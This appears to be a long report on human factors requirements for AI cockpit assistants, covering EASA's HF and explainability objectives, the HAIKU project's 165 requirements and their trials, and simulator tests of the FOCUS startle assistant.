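HF-04 carries over the practice of having a second person check important actions. If the system takes a decision that procedures require someone to validate, it must request a cross-check from the end user, early enough for the user to intervene and through a channel that is free. A pilot who is listening to the radio, for example, would get a visual request. Two pilots who cross-check each other both look at the evidence, but a pilot who is flying by hand may press "accept" on a route change without looking at anything. An applicant would therefore need to measure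 how many wrong proposals pilots catch.

The next objectives deal with disagreement. HF-05 applies to complex situations in normal operations, where stress can make a person fixate on one solution. The system must recognise a poor strategy, propose a better one, and justify it by comparing the options on measures such as time, workload and distance flown. The user can accept or reject the proposal, and the system must act on a rejection.

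HF-06 covers complex situations in abnormal operations. The system must identify the problem and its root cause, propose a solution, explain the consequences and take account of the user's arguments. It must also detect whether it has itself stopped working, is producing inappropriate output or depends on unreliable data. In one of EASA's examples, an assistant that issues clearances by radio should be able to detect that the transmitter has failed and that no aircraft is receiving the clearances.

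Under HF-07, when time is short, the system must detect poor decision-making, alert the user and help. Signs of time pressure include the phase of flight, how fast the user operates the system and stress in the user's voice. EASA adds that one can judge a decision only by the information the person had, and that a single decision rarely needs to be perfect because later ones can correct it. This makes HF-07 hard to meet, because Proxima would have to estimate what the pilot knows and distinguish a harmless imperfection from a mistake that leaves no time for correction.

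HF-08 requires the system to be able to propose alternatives and support its position. The person and the system may work out a solution together, or each may prepare one and compare the two. HF-09 lets them change how tasks are allocated during operations. The pilot could give Proxima the radio for the rest of the flight, or hand over a single check during a busy minute. Airlines now divide such work between the pilot who flies and the pilot who monitors. EASA expects the developers of a system like Proxima to define the roles, which moves decisions about crew organisation from the airline towards the manufacturer.

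Most of these objectives are not yet specific enough for an evaluator to test. "The ability to support shared situation awareness" does not specify who must know what, or how soon. For Proxima, a testable version might read: "Within five seconds of any change in task allocation, the pilot can correctly state who is handling the radio, the route and the landing gear." EASA leaves the applicant to define such measures, subject to the agency's agreement.

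### When the pilot is wrong

HF-03 conflicts with HF-05 to HF-07 when the pilot is mistaken. Under HF-03, Proxima must revise its representation of the situation if the pilot asks. Under the other three, it must detect that the pilot's plan is poor and tell the pilot.

Suppose the Frankfurt controller clears the aircraft to descend to 4,000 feet, but the pilot hears 3,000. Proxima has registered 4,000 and points out the difference. The pilot, busy and sure of the number, tells it to change its figure. If Proxima does so, the two agree and the applicant has met HF-03, but the cockpit has lost its only evidence of the error. HF-07 can no longer help, because EASA has the system assess decisions against its own situation representation, which now treats 3,000 feet as correct. A later objective, HF-27, adds to the problem by requiring applicants to show through trials that the system's representation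 matches the user's awareness, since a perfect match would include the user's mistakes.

Proxima should still accept some corrections. The pilot must be able to tell the system to disregard a faulty source. In both 737 MAX accidents, an assistant that relied on the faulty sensor would have been wrong about the aircraft's state.

EASA's text does not specify which kind of correction the system should accept, or what happens if the pilot ignores an alert under HF-07. Proxima, as described, would monitor the flight path and "intervene where appropriate", which leaves open whose instruction prevails, the question the Tupolev's crew faced at Überlingen.

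The system could reconcile the objectives by keeping two records. One would hold the evidence, such as sensor readings and radio messages, and would change only when new evidence arrives or the pilot declares a source unreliable. The other would hold what the pilot believes and intends, and the pilot could change it at will. Proxima could then plan around the pilot's intentions while still displaying the disagreement and suggesting a way to resolve it, in this case by asking the controller to repeat the altitude. Evaluators could test this by deliberately misleading pilots in a simulator and measuring how many recover.

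This works only if there is time to check. For the last seconds before a collision or a stall, someone must decide in advance whether the pilot or the system prevails in each type of conflict. EASA's general rule for Level 2 is that the end user can override the system at any time. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. In Halldale's article, it warns against any framework that could be read as granting AI operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical contexts. Both positions protect a pilot who is right from a system error, but they offer less protection when a pilot flying alone is wrong, because a system that the pilot can always override cannot take the controls in an emergency as a human co-pilot can.

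### Explanations: EXP-10 to EXP-19

An assistant that disagrees with a pilot has to explain why. EASA sets ten objectives for operational explainability from Level 1B upwards, but adds no explanation requirements at Level 1A, where it considers existing interface rules sufficient. The examples in the right-hand column apply the objectives to Proxima.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Example |
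|---|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Decide which outputs need explaining | A new route does; a routine radio acknowledgement may not |
| EXP-11 | Make explanations clear and unambiguous | Proxima uses standard cockpit terms |
| EXP-12 | Make them relevant, so that the user can judge the decision | It names the weather report behind a proposed diversion |
| EXP-13 | Fit the level of detail to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and their trust in the system | It gives a few words on approach and more in the cruise |
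| EXP-14 | Let the user adjust the detail, where the system allows customisation | The pilot chooses a setting before the flight |
| EXP-15 | Define when explanations are available | Proxima announces that it will lower the landing gear before doing so |
| EXP-16 | Provide more on request | The pilot can ask for the reasons behind a proposal |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that the explanation is valid | The reason given is the one that produced the output |
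| EXP-18 | Train users to respond when the system is outside its design conditions or has low confidence | The pilot has a procedure for each warning |
| EXP-19 | Warn of unsafe operating conditions in time for the user to act | The warning comes before the approach, while the pilot can still take over tasks |

EASA suggests several elements for a relevant explanation: the goal of the action, the system's usual way of reasoning, the factors it considered, the trade-offs it made, its data sources, and the assumptions behind its training. A pilot could not take in all of that during an approach. EASA recognises that long explanations have drawbacks and asks designers to find a compromise.

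Part of that compromise is when the system explains itself. Before the flight, training teaches the pilot how the system tends to behave, which EASA calls "latent explainability". During the flight, the system should give the crew notice of any action that affects how they conduct the operation, such as lowering the landing gear, which changes the aircraft's performance. In time-critical situations, EASA sees no benefit in explaining in real time and would let the explanation come afterwards. The system can follow both principles by announcing an action first and explaining it later. For example, Proxima could say "gear down" beforehand and give its reasons after landing.

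EXP-13 has a less obvious weakness. EASA observes that users who trust a system may accept less detail, while distrustful users may want more. If designers set the level of detail this way, the people most prone to automation bias will get the least information for checking the output. It would be safer to base it on how reliable the system is in the current conditions and how much harm an error could do.

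EXP-17 is probably the hardest to satisfy, and EASA gives no means of compliance for it. A learned system can produce a plausible reason that played little part in its calculation, and a pilot has no way to tell. Invalid explanations may be worse than none because they make a wrong recommendation more convincing. An applicant could test for them by changing the factor an explanation names, such as the forecast wind at an airport, and checking that the recommendation changes accordingly.

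EXP-18 and EXP-19 depend on technical monitoring elsewhere in the framework. The system has to check that its inputs are within the conditions it was designed for, and estimate its confidence in each output. This monitoring partly addresses the concern that a learned system may leave familiar conditions without any sign on the display. The monitoring also makes training part of the requirement, since a confidence warning is useless to a pilot who has no procedure for it.

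### Speech, gestures and changes of channel

CS 25.1302 was written when pilots worked with switches, levers and screens. EASA expects them to talk to AI assistants, and HF-10 to HF-15 cover natural speech. The system must process what the user says and acknowledge the user's intention (HF-10). It must also detect when the user may have missed part of a message (HF-11) or misinterpreted it (HF-12), and then resolve the problem (HF-13). To detect these problems, it can look for signs such as repeated requests and corrected actions. The system must wait its turn to speak unless it has something urgent to report (HF-14). It must also make its capabilities and limits clear, because a human-sounding voice can lead people to expect too much of it (HF-15).

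The alternative is a fixed vocabulary and syntax, like the phrases pilots and controllers use on the radio. Errors are easier to spot in such a language, but the user has to remember the commands, so HF-16 requires the language to be easy to learn. Under HF-17 to HF-20, gestures must be intuitive, and the system must recognise and acknowledge them and distinguish them from accidental movements. EASA advises against requiring gestures when a person's hands are occupied, so they would be of little use to the pilot in the Frankfurt scenario.

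HF-21 to HF-25 concern the choice between communication channels. The user must be able to turn speech off and use another channel. A mute button is not enough for EASA, because the information still has to reach the user. The system must monitor how well a conversation is working, switch between natural and fixed language, and adapt its channel to the task and the user's state. EASA is inconsistent about what should happen when speech recognition deteriorates. Under HF-23, the system would switch from natural to fixed language, but in its discussion of HF-21, EASA says that fixed language is no alternative if the cause is noise or a stressed voice. The ​second position is more cautious, and it means that a cockpit with a talking assistant also needs a full set of screens or switches.

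### Errors, failures and training

EASA expects AI to change the errors people make. It expects errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong output without examining it, to become more likely from Level 1B to 2A and again from 2A to 2B. Errors of omission can arise when a person believes the AI is handling a task that is actually theirs. For example, a pilot might think Proxima is handling the radio when that task is still assigned to the pilot, and a controller's call would go unanswered. EASA also expects slips to matter more because users will have to acknowledge and approve so many outputs, which is a good reason not to treat each approval as proof that the user checked the output.

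HF-26 and HF-28 to HF-30 largely extend CS 25.1302(d). Applicants must reduce errors that the design invites, make the system tolerate the rest, give people a chance to detect them, and ensure the system informs the user when it detects one. HF-27 is newer. In it, EASA proposes "human-AI resource management", an analogue of crew resource management that covers communication, awareness, decisions and teamwork between a person and an AI. The user must be able to tell clearly which allocation pattern is in force and who holds each task. If an AI replaces one of two people, the revised procedures must be at least as effective as two people checking each other.

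When something fails, HF-31 to HF-34 require the system to diagnose the fault, propose a solution, help carry it out and tell the user that it keeps a log. A system that met HF-31 would have told the Überlingen controller that his visual conflict alert was off. An AI that is running normally but giving bad advice is a harder case, because the component that is wrong may also be the one making the diagnosis. As a partial remedy, EASA's framework may require applicants who cannot fully verify or explain a learned model to add a separate monitor that can disable it and bring in a conventional backup. EASA notes that this protection may need to be independent of the AI.

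The provisions on training are much less specific. Applicants should identify the new competencies users need, assess the risk of skill fade and address it through training. Organisations operating the system should ensure that licences and certificates take AI into account. EASA does not specify what pilots should practise or how often. In the Frankfurt scenario, a pilot who has relied on automation for months has to fly an approach by hand, alone, while supervising an assistant. An airline would need to know how much recent manual flying this requires, but the objectives give no figure or method for finding one.

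### Are large language models allowed?

Kirwan's *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* states that the AI Act currently rules out large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, for safety-critical systems because they can hallucinate, or produce plausible but false output. Kirwan therefore limits his requirements to other forms of machine learning, although a conversational assistant would be an obvious use for a large language model.

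The EU AI Act does not ban any type of model from safety components. Its list of prohibited practices, in Article 5, covers uses such as social scoring and harmful manipulation. The requirements for high-risk systems apply regardless of the technology. A language model would have difficulty meeting those on accuracy and robustness, but developers may try to provide evidence that it does.

EASA's documents also count against Kirwan's reading. Issue 02 includes large language models in the agency's AI plans, although its detailed guidance covers only supervised and unsupervised learning. Its means of compliance for HF-10 mention a language model as an example of a speech interface, provided users can easily detect wrong interpretations. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Issue 03 explicitly brings language models into scope and allows off-the-shelf models, subject to careful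 evaluation and strict limits on criticality. AVweb reported that EASA's annual AI conference in Cologne in September 2026 included a session on research into language models.

In practice, Kirwan's conclusion holds up better than his legal argument, because a manufacturer that wanted to put a language model in charge of a safety-critical cockpit task would find no settled method of showing compliance. A limited role is more realistic. For example, the model could turn a pilot's spoken request into a command from a fixed list, and the pilot could confirm it on a screen before it was carried out. If the model hallucinated a wrong command, the pilot could reject it, though this would still depend on the pilot reading the screen.

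### The FAA and the word "teammate"

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) includes avoiding the personification of AI among its guiding principles. The FAA regards AI as a tool and keeps responsibility with the people who design and use it. It intends to work within the existing aviation safety system and to introduce AI gradually, starting where the risk is low. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. It has no counterpart to EASA's objectives for negotiation, shared awareness or changes in task allocation.

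William Kaliardos, a human factors specialist at the FAA, argued in 2023 against describing automation as a teammate. His objection is reasonable because users who hear the word may assume that a machine, like a human teammate, has duties, can answer for a mistake and understands what is at stake. The word can also hide gaps in a specification. "The AI supports the pilot as a team member" sounds complete but leaves out which task the AI performs, what data it uses and what happens when it stops.

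On the European side, Kirwan acknowledges the view that AI is "just more automation", but thinks it may no longer hold once a system reaches Level 2B. Engineers who think of AI only as a tool might not ask how a pilot rejects an argument from the AI or learns that a task has been reassigned. Crew resource management offers decades of experience with these problems.

EASA's own language is inconsistent. It adopted the term "situation representation" to avoid personifying AI, yet predicts in the same chapter that AI-based systems "will soon become teammates". However, EASA and the FAA are close on accountability, since EASA keeps it with the end user throughout Level 2.

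The vocabulary matters less than whether each requirement can be restated as specific functions. HF-03 can, because "shared situation awareness" becomes a display of the altitude, route and task allocation that the system is using, with a warning when they differ from the pilot's entries. An evaluator can test that without deciding whether Proxima is a teammate. Restating the requirement this way also reveals a problem that tends to seem less serious when the pilot and system are called a "team". At Level 2B the end user has only partial authority, so the pilot of Proxima's aircraft could be accountable for a decision that the system made and that the pilot had only seconds to notice.

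## The HAIKU project's 165 requirements

EASA wrote its objectives for the organisation that seeks approval for an AI system. The European research project HAIKU produced a larger set of human factors requirements that also applies to the airline or air traffic control provider that will use the system. The requirements cover staffing, pay and legal protection as well as displays and explanations. Barry Kirwan of EUROCONTROL published them in April 2025 in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*.

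HAIKU ran from September 2022 to August 2025 and cost about €8.2 million, of which the EU contributed €5.8 million, according to TRIMIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*. Its partners explored six uses of AI, and Kirwan relied mainly on three: an assistant that directs a startled pilot's attention, one that suggests airports to a crew that has to divert, and one that proposes the order in which aircraft use a runway.

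### How Kirwan derived the set

Kirwan first limited the requirements to machine learning systems at EASA's Levels 1A to 3A. He left out large language models because of his reading of the AI Act, so the requirements may need additions if manufacturers start using these models.

He then reviewed seventy years of human factors research under 17 themes and considered what AI would change in each. Kirwan calls the choice of themes "somewhat subjective", since it draws on his own four decades of work in aviation, nuclear power and petrochemicals. Three of the themes show how the review led to requirements:

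- **Human-centred automation.** After the early glass cockpit accidents, the NASA researcher Charles Billings drew up principles for automation. One was that each part of a system must know what the others intend. Kirwan expects this to be difficult with AI, which may change its goals as a situation develops. One of his requirements is therefore that a person can monitor and adjust those goals.
- **Automation bias.** The psychologist Raja Parasuraman found it in experienced and new users alike, and training does not easily cure it. Kirwan adds that future pilots who have always flown with AI may have no independent experience to compare with its advice. His requirements include uncertainty estimates on request and knowledge of the AI's data sources.
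- **Hazard analysis.** Analysts need to know how each part of a system can fail. For AI, Kirwan finds two gaps: a way to predict which failures are likely in a particular use, and an understanding of how people and AI fail together. He suggests simulations that last months to fill the second gap. Meanwhile, his requirements call for pilots and controllers to take part in hazard analysis and to train on the AI's typical errors.

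The third step was to turn the gaps into requirements that designers could use. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) explains that this work started from the SESAR process. The version in that paper had 160 questions in nine areas. The 2025 version has eight areas, and Kirwan aligned it with EASA's 2024 guidance, which came out after he had written the original set.

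Kirwan wrote the requirements as questions, such as "can the human reject a task?" The January 2025 preprint of *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* gives three reasons: the set is meant to help designers, not to serve as a test for certification; nobody yet knows the best solution to many of the problems; and questions may encourage designers to think more creatively than instructions would. However, a question doesn't specify what counts as passing.

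In the fourth step, Kirwan tried the questions on HAIKU's prototypes.

### Eight areas and seventeen categories

| Area | Categories, with the number of requirements in each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human-centred design | Human-centred design (5) | 5 |
| 2. Roles and responsibilities | Autonomy of the person and the AI (7); balance of tasks between them (13); human oversight (10) | 30 |
| 3. Sense-making | Shared situation awareness (12); trustworthy information (12); explainability (13); abnormal events, degraded modes and emergencies (7) | 44 |
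| 4. Communication | Human-AI dialogue (10); speech and gestures (11) | 21 |
| 5. Teamworking | Teamworking (11) | 11 |
| 6. Errors and failure management | Errors and failure management (13) | 13 |
| 7. Competencies and training | New competencies (9); new training needs (9) | 18 |
| 8. Organisational readiness | Staffing (8); user acceptance (9); ethics and wellbeing (8) | 25 |

These counts add up to 167, although Kirwan gives the total as 165, but the difference has no practical effect. The preprint has the same counts and total, so the discrepancy did not arise during journal production.

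Sense-making, the largest area, covers situation awareness as well as why something is happening and why the AI reached its assessment. The last two areas, which concern the organisation more than the equipment, contain 43 requirements, about a quarter of the total.

Kirwan counts 51 requirements that also appear in EASA's guidance, some in different words. Many of the other 114 are conventional rules that older sets already contain, such as avoiding clutter on displays. Kirwan kept them because an AI assistant's display has to be readable too. Neither version of the paper prints the whole set. The journal article lists 43 requirements as examples, and the preprint lists 62, some of which also appear in the article.

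### What it adds to SESAR and EASA

The comparison below uses the SESAR process's four areas and the human factors (HF) and explainability (EXP) objectives in EASA's 2024 Concept Paper.

| HAIKU area | Closest SESAR area | Closest EASA provisions | Main additions in HAIKU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | None; user involvement is part of the method | HF-27, which calls for trials | Users join the project team and the hazard analysis |
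| Roles and responsibilities | Human roles | HF-04, HF-09, HF-27 | Whether the person's remaining tasks form a worthwhile job |
| Sense-making | The human and the system | HF-01 to HF-08, EXP-10 to EXP-19 | Access to data the AI ignored; control over what it optimises |
| Communication | Teams and communication | HF-10 to HF-25 | No imitation of emotion; disclosure of what the AI monitors |
| Teamworking | Teams and communication | HF-27 | Enough skilled people to recover from an AI failure |
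| Errors and failure management | The human and the system | HF-26, HF-28 to HF-34, EXP-18, EXP-19 | Displays that bypass the AI; practice with wrong advice |
| Competencies and training | Transition factors | General provisions on competencies, licences and skill fade | Whether the AI's monitoring feeds into assessments of staff |
| Organisational readiness | Transition factors | Some overlap on ethics and data protection | Pay, liability and Just Culture |

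HAIKU and EASA overlap most on sense-making and communication. In those areas, EASA's text is often more useful to a manufacturer because it suggests ways to comply. HAIKU goes furthest beyond EASA in areas that concern people's jobs.

EASA requires that the user can tell who holds each task. HAIKU's 13 requirements on the balance of tasks also cover whether the roles left to people are consistent and whether users find them meaningful. Kirwan wants to avoid the "left-over principle", the practice Bainbridge criticised of giving people whatever designers can't automate. A controller could know which tasks are theirs and still have a poor job made up of monitoring and occasional emergencies.

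Just Culture is the principle that people are not punished for honest mistakes, so that they report them. EU law has protected such reporting in aviation since 2014. HAIKU requires an organisation to work out whether AI will affect this protection. Kirwan describes a double bind in which a pilot who follows faulty AI advice may have to explain in court why they didn't recognise the fault, while a pilot who rejects good advice may have to explain that decision. The AI can't be prosecuted, and a judge who knows the outcome may think the right choice was obvious. Kirwan suggests rehearsing hypothetical cases with lawyers before an accident happens.

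One of the staffing questions is, "Will new or existing staff be paid lower wages?" A manufacturer can't answer this, and an aviation safety authority would probably not refuse approval over it. But Kirwan argues that such issues can determine whether staff accept a system and use it fully. They also affect the safety case, because an assistant provides none of the benefits its designers assumed if controllers switch it off.

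### Requirements that older sets lack

Several requirements protect a person's ability to check the AI. One requires "sufficient 'unfiltered' (non-AI) displays of critical functions" so that users can verify the true state of the aircraft or traffic. Kirwan argues that these displays are needed because an explanation only approximates what a learned system did and may not expose a mistake. However, the wording allows a conventional display to share a sensor with the AI, and if that sensor is faulty, the display will repeat the error. On the 737 MAX, the bad sensor reading wrongly triggered MCAS and also set off conventional cockpit warnings. A stricter requirement would specify an independent data source for each critical function.

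Another requirement reads, "If the AI is making trade-offs, are these made visible to the human?" An assistant might recommend an airport with better passenger connections but a smaller fuel margin, and the crew should see that it weighed one against the other. EASA mentions trade-offs as one possible element of an explanation, whereas HAIKU makes them a separate requirement. HAIKU also asks whether users can view data that the AI ignored, such as outliers. An assistant might discard a wind report because it differs from all the others, but if the wind has just changed, that report may be the only correct one.

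Other requirements concern control. If the AI decides when to transfer tasks between itself and the person, the person should be able to reject a task. For example, a pilot in the middle of an approach might refuse to take back the radio, and the designers must decide who then answers the controller. Under a related requirement, designers check whether the person has enough information to take over safely if the AI "cedes control to the human unexpectedly". Conventional displays show the state of the aircraft, but the pilot may also need to know which steps the AI had completed and which it had only started.

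One requirement in the preprint is that it should be clear that the AI "won't interfere with existing alerts and warning systems", such as TCAS. If an assistant recommended a descent while TCAS ordered a climb, the pilots would face the same dilemma as the Tupolev crew at Überlingen, but with both instructions coming from inside the cockpit. The designers could prevent this by silencing the assistant's advice on climbs and descents whenever TCAS issues an order.

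Another HAIKU requirement concerns whether there are "sufficient skilled human crew" to recover the aircraft or the traffic situation if the AI fails. CS 25.1302 assumes a qualified crew and addresses whether the equipment suits them, whereas this requirement addresses whether the crew can handle the equipment's failures. A better display can't make up for a lack of skilled crew. The requirement is particularly demanding for single-pilot aircraft, because the pilot may already be overloaded when the assistant stops working.

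The training requirements include the question "Has the human seen examples of AI incorrect information/advice in simulation training?" EASA's EXP-18 covers training for situations where the system has low confidence or is outside its design conditions. HAIKU's wording also covers wrong advice given when the system shows high confidence, which is harder to train for because the pilot gets no warning to start checking.

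Finally, users should know what the AI monitors about them, such as their speech, heart rate or eye movements. Kirwan notes that pilots may fear such data could raise doubts about their medical fitness, on which their licences depend. The preprint also includes the questions of whether the monitoring will feed into competency assessments and whether users will know. These requirements ensure disclosure but don't protect users, because an airline could comply by telling pilots that it will use the data against them.

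### Which requirements apply when

Kirwan links the areas to technology readiness levels (TRLs), a nine-point scale of design maturity that NASA developed, because a concept on paper can't satisfy a requirement about simulator training.

- **TRL 1–2, early concept.** The team decides who will be in charge, whether one person or several will use the AI, how users will interact with it and how they will share situation awareness. It should already involve pilots or controllers.
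- **TRL 3–4, first prototypes.** Sense-making becomes crucial as the team walks through scenarios. Communication and teamworking take shape.
- **TRL 5–6, realistic simulation.** Users test a full prototype, and the team studies the errors and failures that occur as well as those that could occur in service.
- **TRL 7–9, preparation for service.** Training, competencies, staffing, acceptance and wellbeing become the main concerns.

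Kirwan regards technology readiness levels (TRLs) 3 to 6 as critical because the way people and the AI interact is set during those stages. After that, training is the only major way to improve performance, and he considers training people to operate a badly designed system a poor strategy. He also recommends monitoring the system closely during its first 6 to 12 months of service.

During a review, a team can mark a question "to be decided" or "not applicable" and return to it later. This is practical, but leaving the organisational questions until TRL 7 is risky. If an assistant requires more manual flying practice than an airline can provide, the manufacturer should find out while it can still change the design. Similarly, Kirwan would consider staffing early because it can be a "deal-breaker".

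A technology can also mature faster than the preparations for its users. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) tracks those preparations on a second scale, human readiness levels, which also has nine points. At level 6, for example, developers have demonstrated the design for users in a realistic simulation or the actual environment. The two scales should stay aligned, because a gap puts a development programme at risk.

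### The trial on HAIKU's prototypes

Between December 2023 and January 2025, Kirwan applied the requirements to the three prototypes, usually spending a full day with each design team. According to Kirwan and colleagues, a human factors specialist leads such a review, which also includes the design owner, an AI developer and at least one pilot or controller who has used the system in a simulation or mock-up. They answer each question and record their reasons. An eight-hour day would leave them less than three minutes for each of the 165 questions, although they can pass quickly over those that don't yet apply.

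The best-documented review took place in December 2023 at ENAC, the French civil aviation university in Toulouse, and concerned the startle assistant. Pilots had just finished the first simulations. The review raised 27 issues for the design team to consider, either as possible design changes or as points to test in the second round of simulations. They led to several kinds of work:

- changes to how the assistant communicates, including its on/off indication and spoken guidance;
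- new measurements, such as the pilot's workload;
- questions about the concept, including whether pilots could keep a strategic overview, whether to adapt the assistant to individual pilots, and whether it might interfere with other alerts;
- a structured hazard analysis to identify failures and ways to recover from them.

Some of the 27 issues were design changes, such as the spoken callouts the team added after pilots suggested them. Others were only topics to consider.

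In the other reviews, the team behind the diversion assistant found the questions on roles and sense-making most useful, while the runway team benefited most from those on interaction and failures. The runway team noted that users had found some levels of explanation unclear and that some had missed the arrows marking a changed sequence. Kirwan also applied the requirements to a more mature safety tool at London Luton Airport, where the discussion also covered staffing, competencies and training.

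The questions did not find every problem. Kirwan and colleagues combined them with a step-by-step map of what the person and the AI do, and an analysis of what could go wrong at each step. For the runway assistant, this analysis covered the case where one controller replaces another just as the AI is changing the sequence, and it led to a proposal to add a short briefing on the assistant to the handover checklist. A general list of questions is less likely to reveal a problem that depends on two events happening at once. Each analysis typically took one to five days, a small effort compared with redesigning a finished product.

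### How far the evidence goes

The trial shows that design teams can use the set and that it prompts them to reconsider their designs. All the teams found it useful, but they belonged to the project that produced it, and Kirwan both wrote the set and reported the results. The trial did not compare the set with another method. The SESAR process or EASA's objectives might have raised many of the same 27 issues, and a day's discussion with a human factors specialist might have raised some of them. The published results do not show whether two teams reviewing the same prototype would give the same answers.

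Without pass thresholds, a question could be answered "yes" despite known gaps. One question covers both whether users trust the AI without over-trusting it and whether they learn to recognise its malfunctions. The recorded answer for the three prototypes is "yes", but according to the explanation beside it, nobody taught the users to recognise malfunctions, and the users knew they were working with prototypes, which may have made them more cautious than they would be after months of reliable service.

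Another question is whether the person is still in charge. The answer is again "yes" for all three, but the runway assistant implements its proposed sequence if the controller does nothing for a short time. That puts it at level 6 on Sheridan's scale, and a yes/no answer can't show how often a controller would notice a bad proposal in time to veto it.

To use the set for approval, an organisation would have to turn the questions into measurable requirements. For example, "Can the human detect errors by the AI and intercede accordingly?" could become "In simulated peak traffic, controllers reject at least 95% of unsafe sequences before they take effect." The 95% is illustrative, and the right figure would depend on how often the AI proposes an unsafe sequence and what other protections exist.

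The requirements on training and organisational readiness have been tested least. Most of them did not yet apply to the three main prototypes, and the Luton review covered only some of them, for a tool that analyses safety data and takes no part in controlling aircraft. This weakens the set in the areas where it adds most to EASA's objectives. Kirwan's questions on skill loss, licensing, pay and Just Culture are sensible, but no one has shown that answering them helps an airline or air traffic control provider prepare better.

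### Since the project ended

HAIKU planned to publish the results of all its reviews by the end of 2025. CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety* lists among the final deliverables a second validation report and a report on how the project's approach to safety, human factors and security performed in the case studies. Two others cover areas that the trial left largely untested. One contains recommendations on future staffing and team-based safety practices, and the other recommends training paths for the skills people will need. The project had already developed a concept of "AI CRM", a version of crew resource management for pilots who work with AI, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*.

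The 2026 framework by Stroeve and colleagues offers a way to deal with the missing thresholds. Its ten areas include human factors, safety, security and liability. Before an assessment, the team agrees with the people affected on what performance would be acceptable in each area. It then rates the design in each area as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable, and gives two ratings if the evidence is insufficient to choose between them. An unacceptable rating in any area sends the design back for changes, so a good result for efficiency can't compensate for an unsafe interface.

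The framework came from a different project, HUCAN, but Kirwan is one of its three authors and they tried it on HAIKU's runway assistant, so the trial was not an independent test of HAIKU's work. They describe their findings as qualitative. No outside team appears to have published a trial of the 165 requirements. A useful trial would give two teams the same prototype, one with HAIKU's questions and the other with the SESAR process, and compare the problems each team predicts with those that pilots or controllers later encounter in the simulator.

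## An assistant that directs a startled pilot's attention

Startle is the body's reflex to a sudden, intense stimulus such as a loud bang. Surprise is the reaction to something that doesn't match what one expected. A lightning strike usually causes both, while an odd instruction from a controller may cause only surprise. Startle wears off quickly, but perhaps not quickly enough for a pilot close to the ground. Sharma, Duchevet and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals*, cite experiments in which startled people were worse at tracking tasks for about two seconds and took up to ten seconds to return to normal. On a visual matching task, performance suffered for up to 31 seconds.

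Such events are fairly common. *Human Factors Associated with Startle and Surprise Events in Aviation* describes a keyword search of 38,655 confidential US incident reports from 2012 to 2022, which found language related to startle or surprise in 2,642 of them (6.8%). The search couldn't separate serious startles from mild ones, so the figure is only a rough guide.

FOCUS (Flight Operational Companion for Unexpected Situations) is the startle assistant that ENAC built for the HAIKU project. ENAC designed it for a pilot flying alone, who has no colleague to take the controls or point out that the speed is falling.

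### How FOCUS works

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes the full concept as a loop:

1. Body sensors measure signals such as heart rate, breathing and skin conductance. A classifier uses them to decide whether the pilot is startled. It relies on gradient boosting, a machine learning technique that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.
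2. An eye tracker records where the pilot is looking.
3. FOCUS works out where the pilot should be looking, based on data from the aircraft and the standard operating procedure for the event.
4. If the two differ, FOCUS highlights the neglected parameter, such as the vertical speed, on the cockpit display.
5. When the pilot looks at it, the highlight disappears and FOCUS moves on to the next parameter. If the pilot is already looking there, nothing lights up.

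The prototype described in *FOCUS* (Duchevet, Vo and colleagues, 2024) highlights a parameter when its score falls too low. The score drops while the pilot isn't looking at the parameter. It also depends on how important the parameter is and how fast it is changing, so a rapidly falling speed should trigger a highlight sooner than a steady heading. Below one threshold, a "caution" box appears around the parameter, and below a second, the box changes to a red "warning".

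FOCUS is also meant to calm the pilot. The cockpit lighting and screen edges glow green, brightening and dimming over a ten-second cycle, and the pilot breathes in and out with the light. A wristband vibrates 60 times a minute to imitate a slow heartbeat. The electronic flight bag, a screen beside the pilot's window, shows the pilot's heart rate, an overall situation awareness score and a small diagram of what to check. The pilot can also use it to switch each function on or off.

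Startle detection, the first step of the loop, is the least developed. In the first simulator trial, an experimenter did the detecting. Kirwan presents the classifier as part of FOCUS, but in *Digital Assistant in Aviation*, Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2025), three of whom helped build FOCUS, still list automatic detection as a future addition. The published trial results therefore show what FOCUS does once it is on, but not whether it would come on at the right time.

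### Two rounds in the simulator

In the first round, five professional pilots each flew an Airbus A320 simulator alone after about 20 minutes of practice. In one scenario, lightning struck the aircraft on final approach with a loud bang and a flash, and the electrical damage disconnected the automation. In the other, cargo came loose just after take-off and the nose pitched up sharply. All five flew the lightning scenario, but only three had time to fly the cargo scenario.

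The lightning strike startled the pilots as intended. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated their startle at 7.0 on average and their surprise at 7.6, compared with 3.7 and 5 for the cargo shift. The researchers used body sensors to confirm these reactions, and the pilots answered questionnaires and gave interviews afterwards.

Pilots liked the attention guidance best and rated its usefulness at 3.85 out of 5. One had missed a change in speed until FOCUS highlighted it. Another thought he would have checked the right instruments anyway, but that the boxes saved him time. The red boxes were less popular. When a pilot neglected several instruments, red boxes accumulated on the main flight display until it was unclear which to look at first. The eye tracker also several times failed to detect pilots looking at the heading or at their alignment with the runway, so those boxes stayed red.

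The calming functions fared worse. Pilots found it hard to follow the breathing light while dealing with failed automation, and none noticed the wristband during the scenarios. None found the heart rate display useful, and once the emergency began, they had no attention to spare for the flight bag.

ENAC then added spoken callouts such as "vertical speed!" to back up the boxes, and tested the revised design with twelve pilots in a second round. In April 2025, Kirwan said the results were still being analyzed and gave no figures. The review by Causse and colleagues covers only the first round.

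The first round doesn't support Kirwan's conclusion that the two rounds show FOCUS helping startled pilots regain situation awareness and control quickly. Duchevet and colleagues describe no flights without the assistant, so there is no baseline for judging the pilots' recovery, and they report no statistical analysis because the sample was too small. The pilots felt that FOCUS helped them stay aware of the situation, but were unsure whether it reduced the effects of startle and surprise.

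### Who knows what in the emergency

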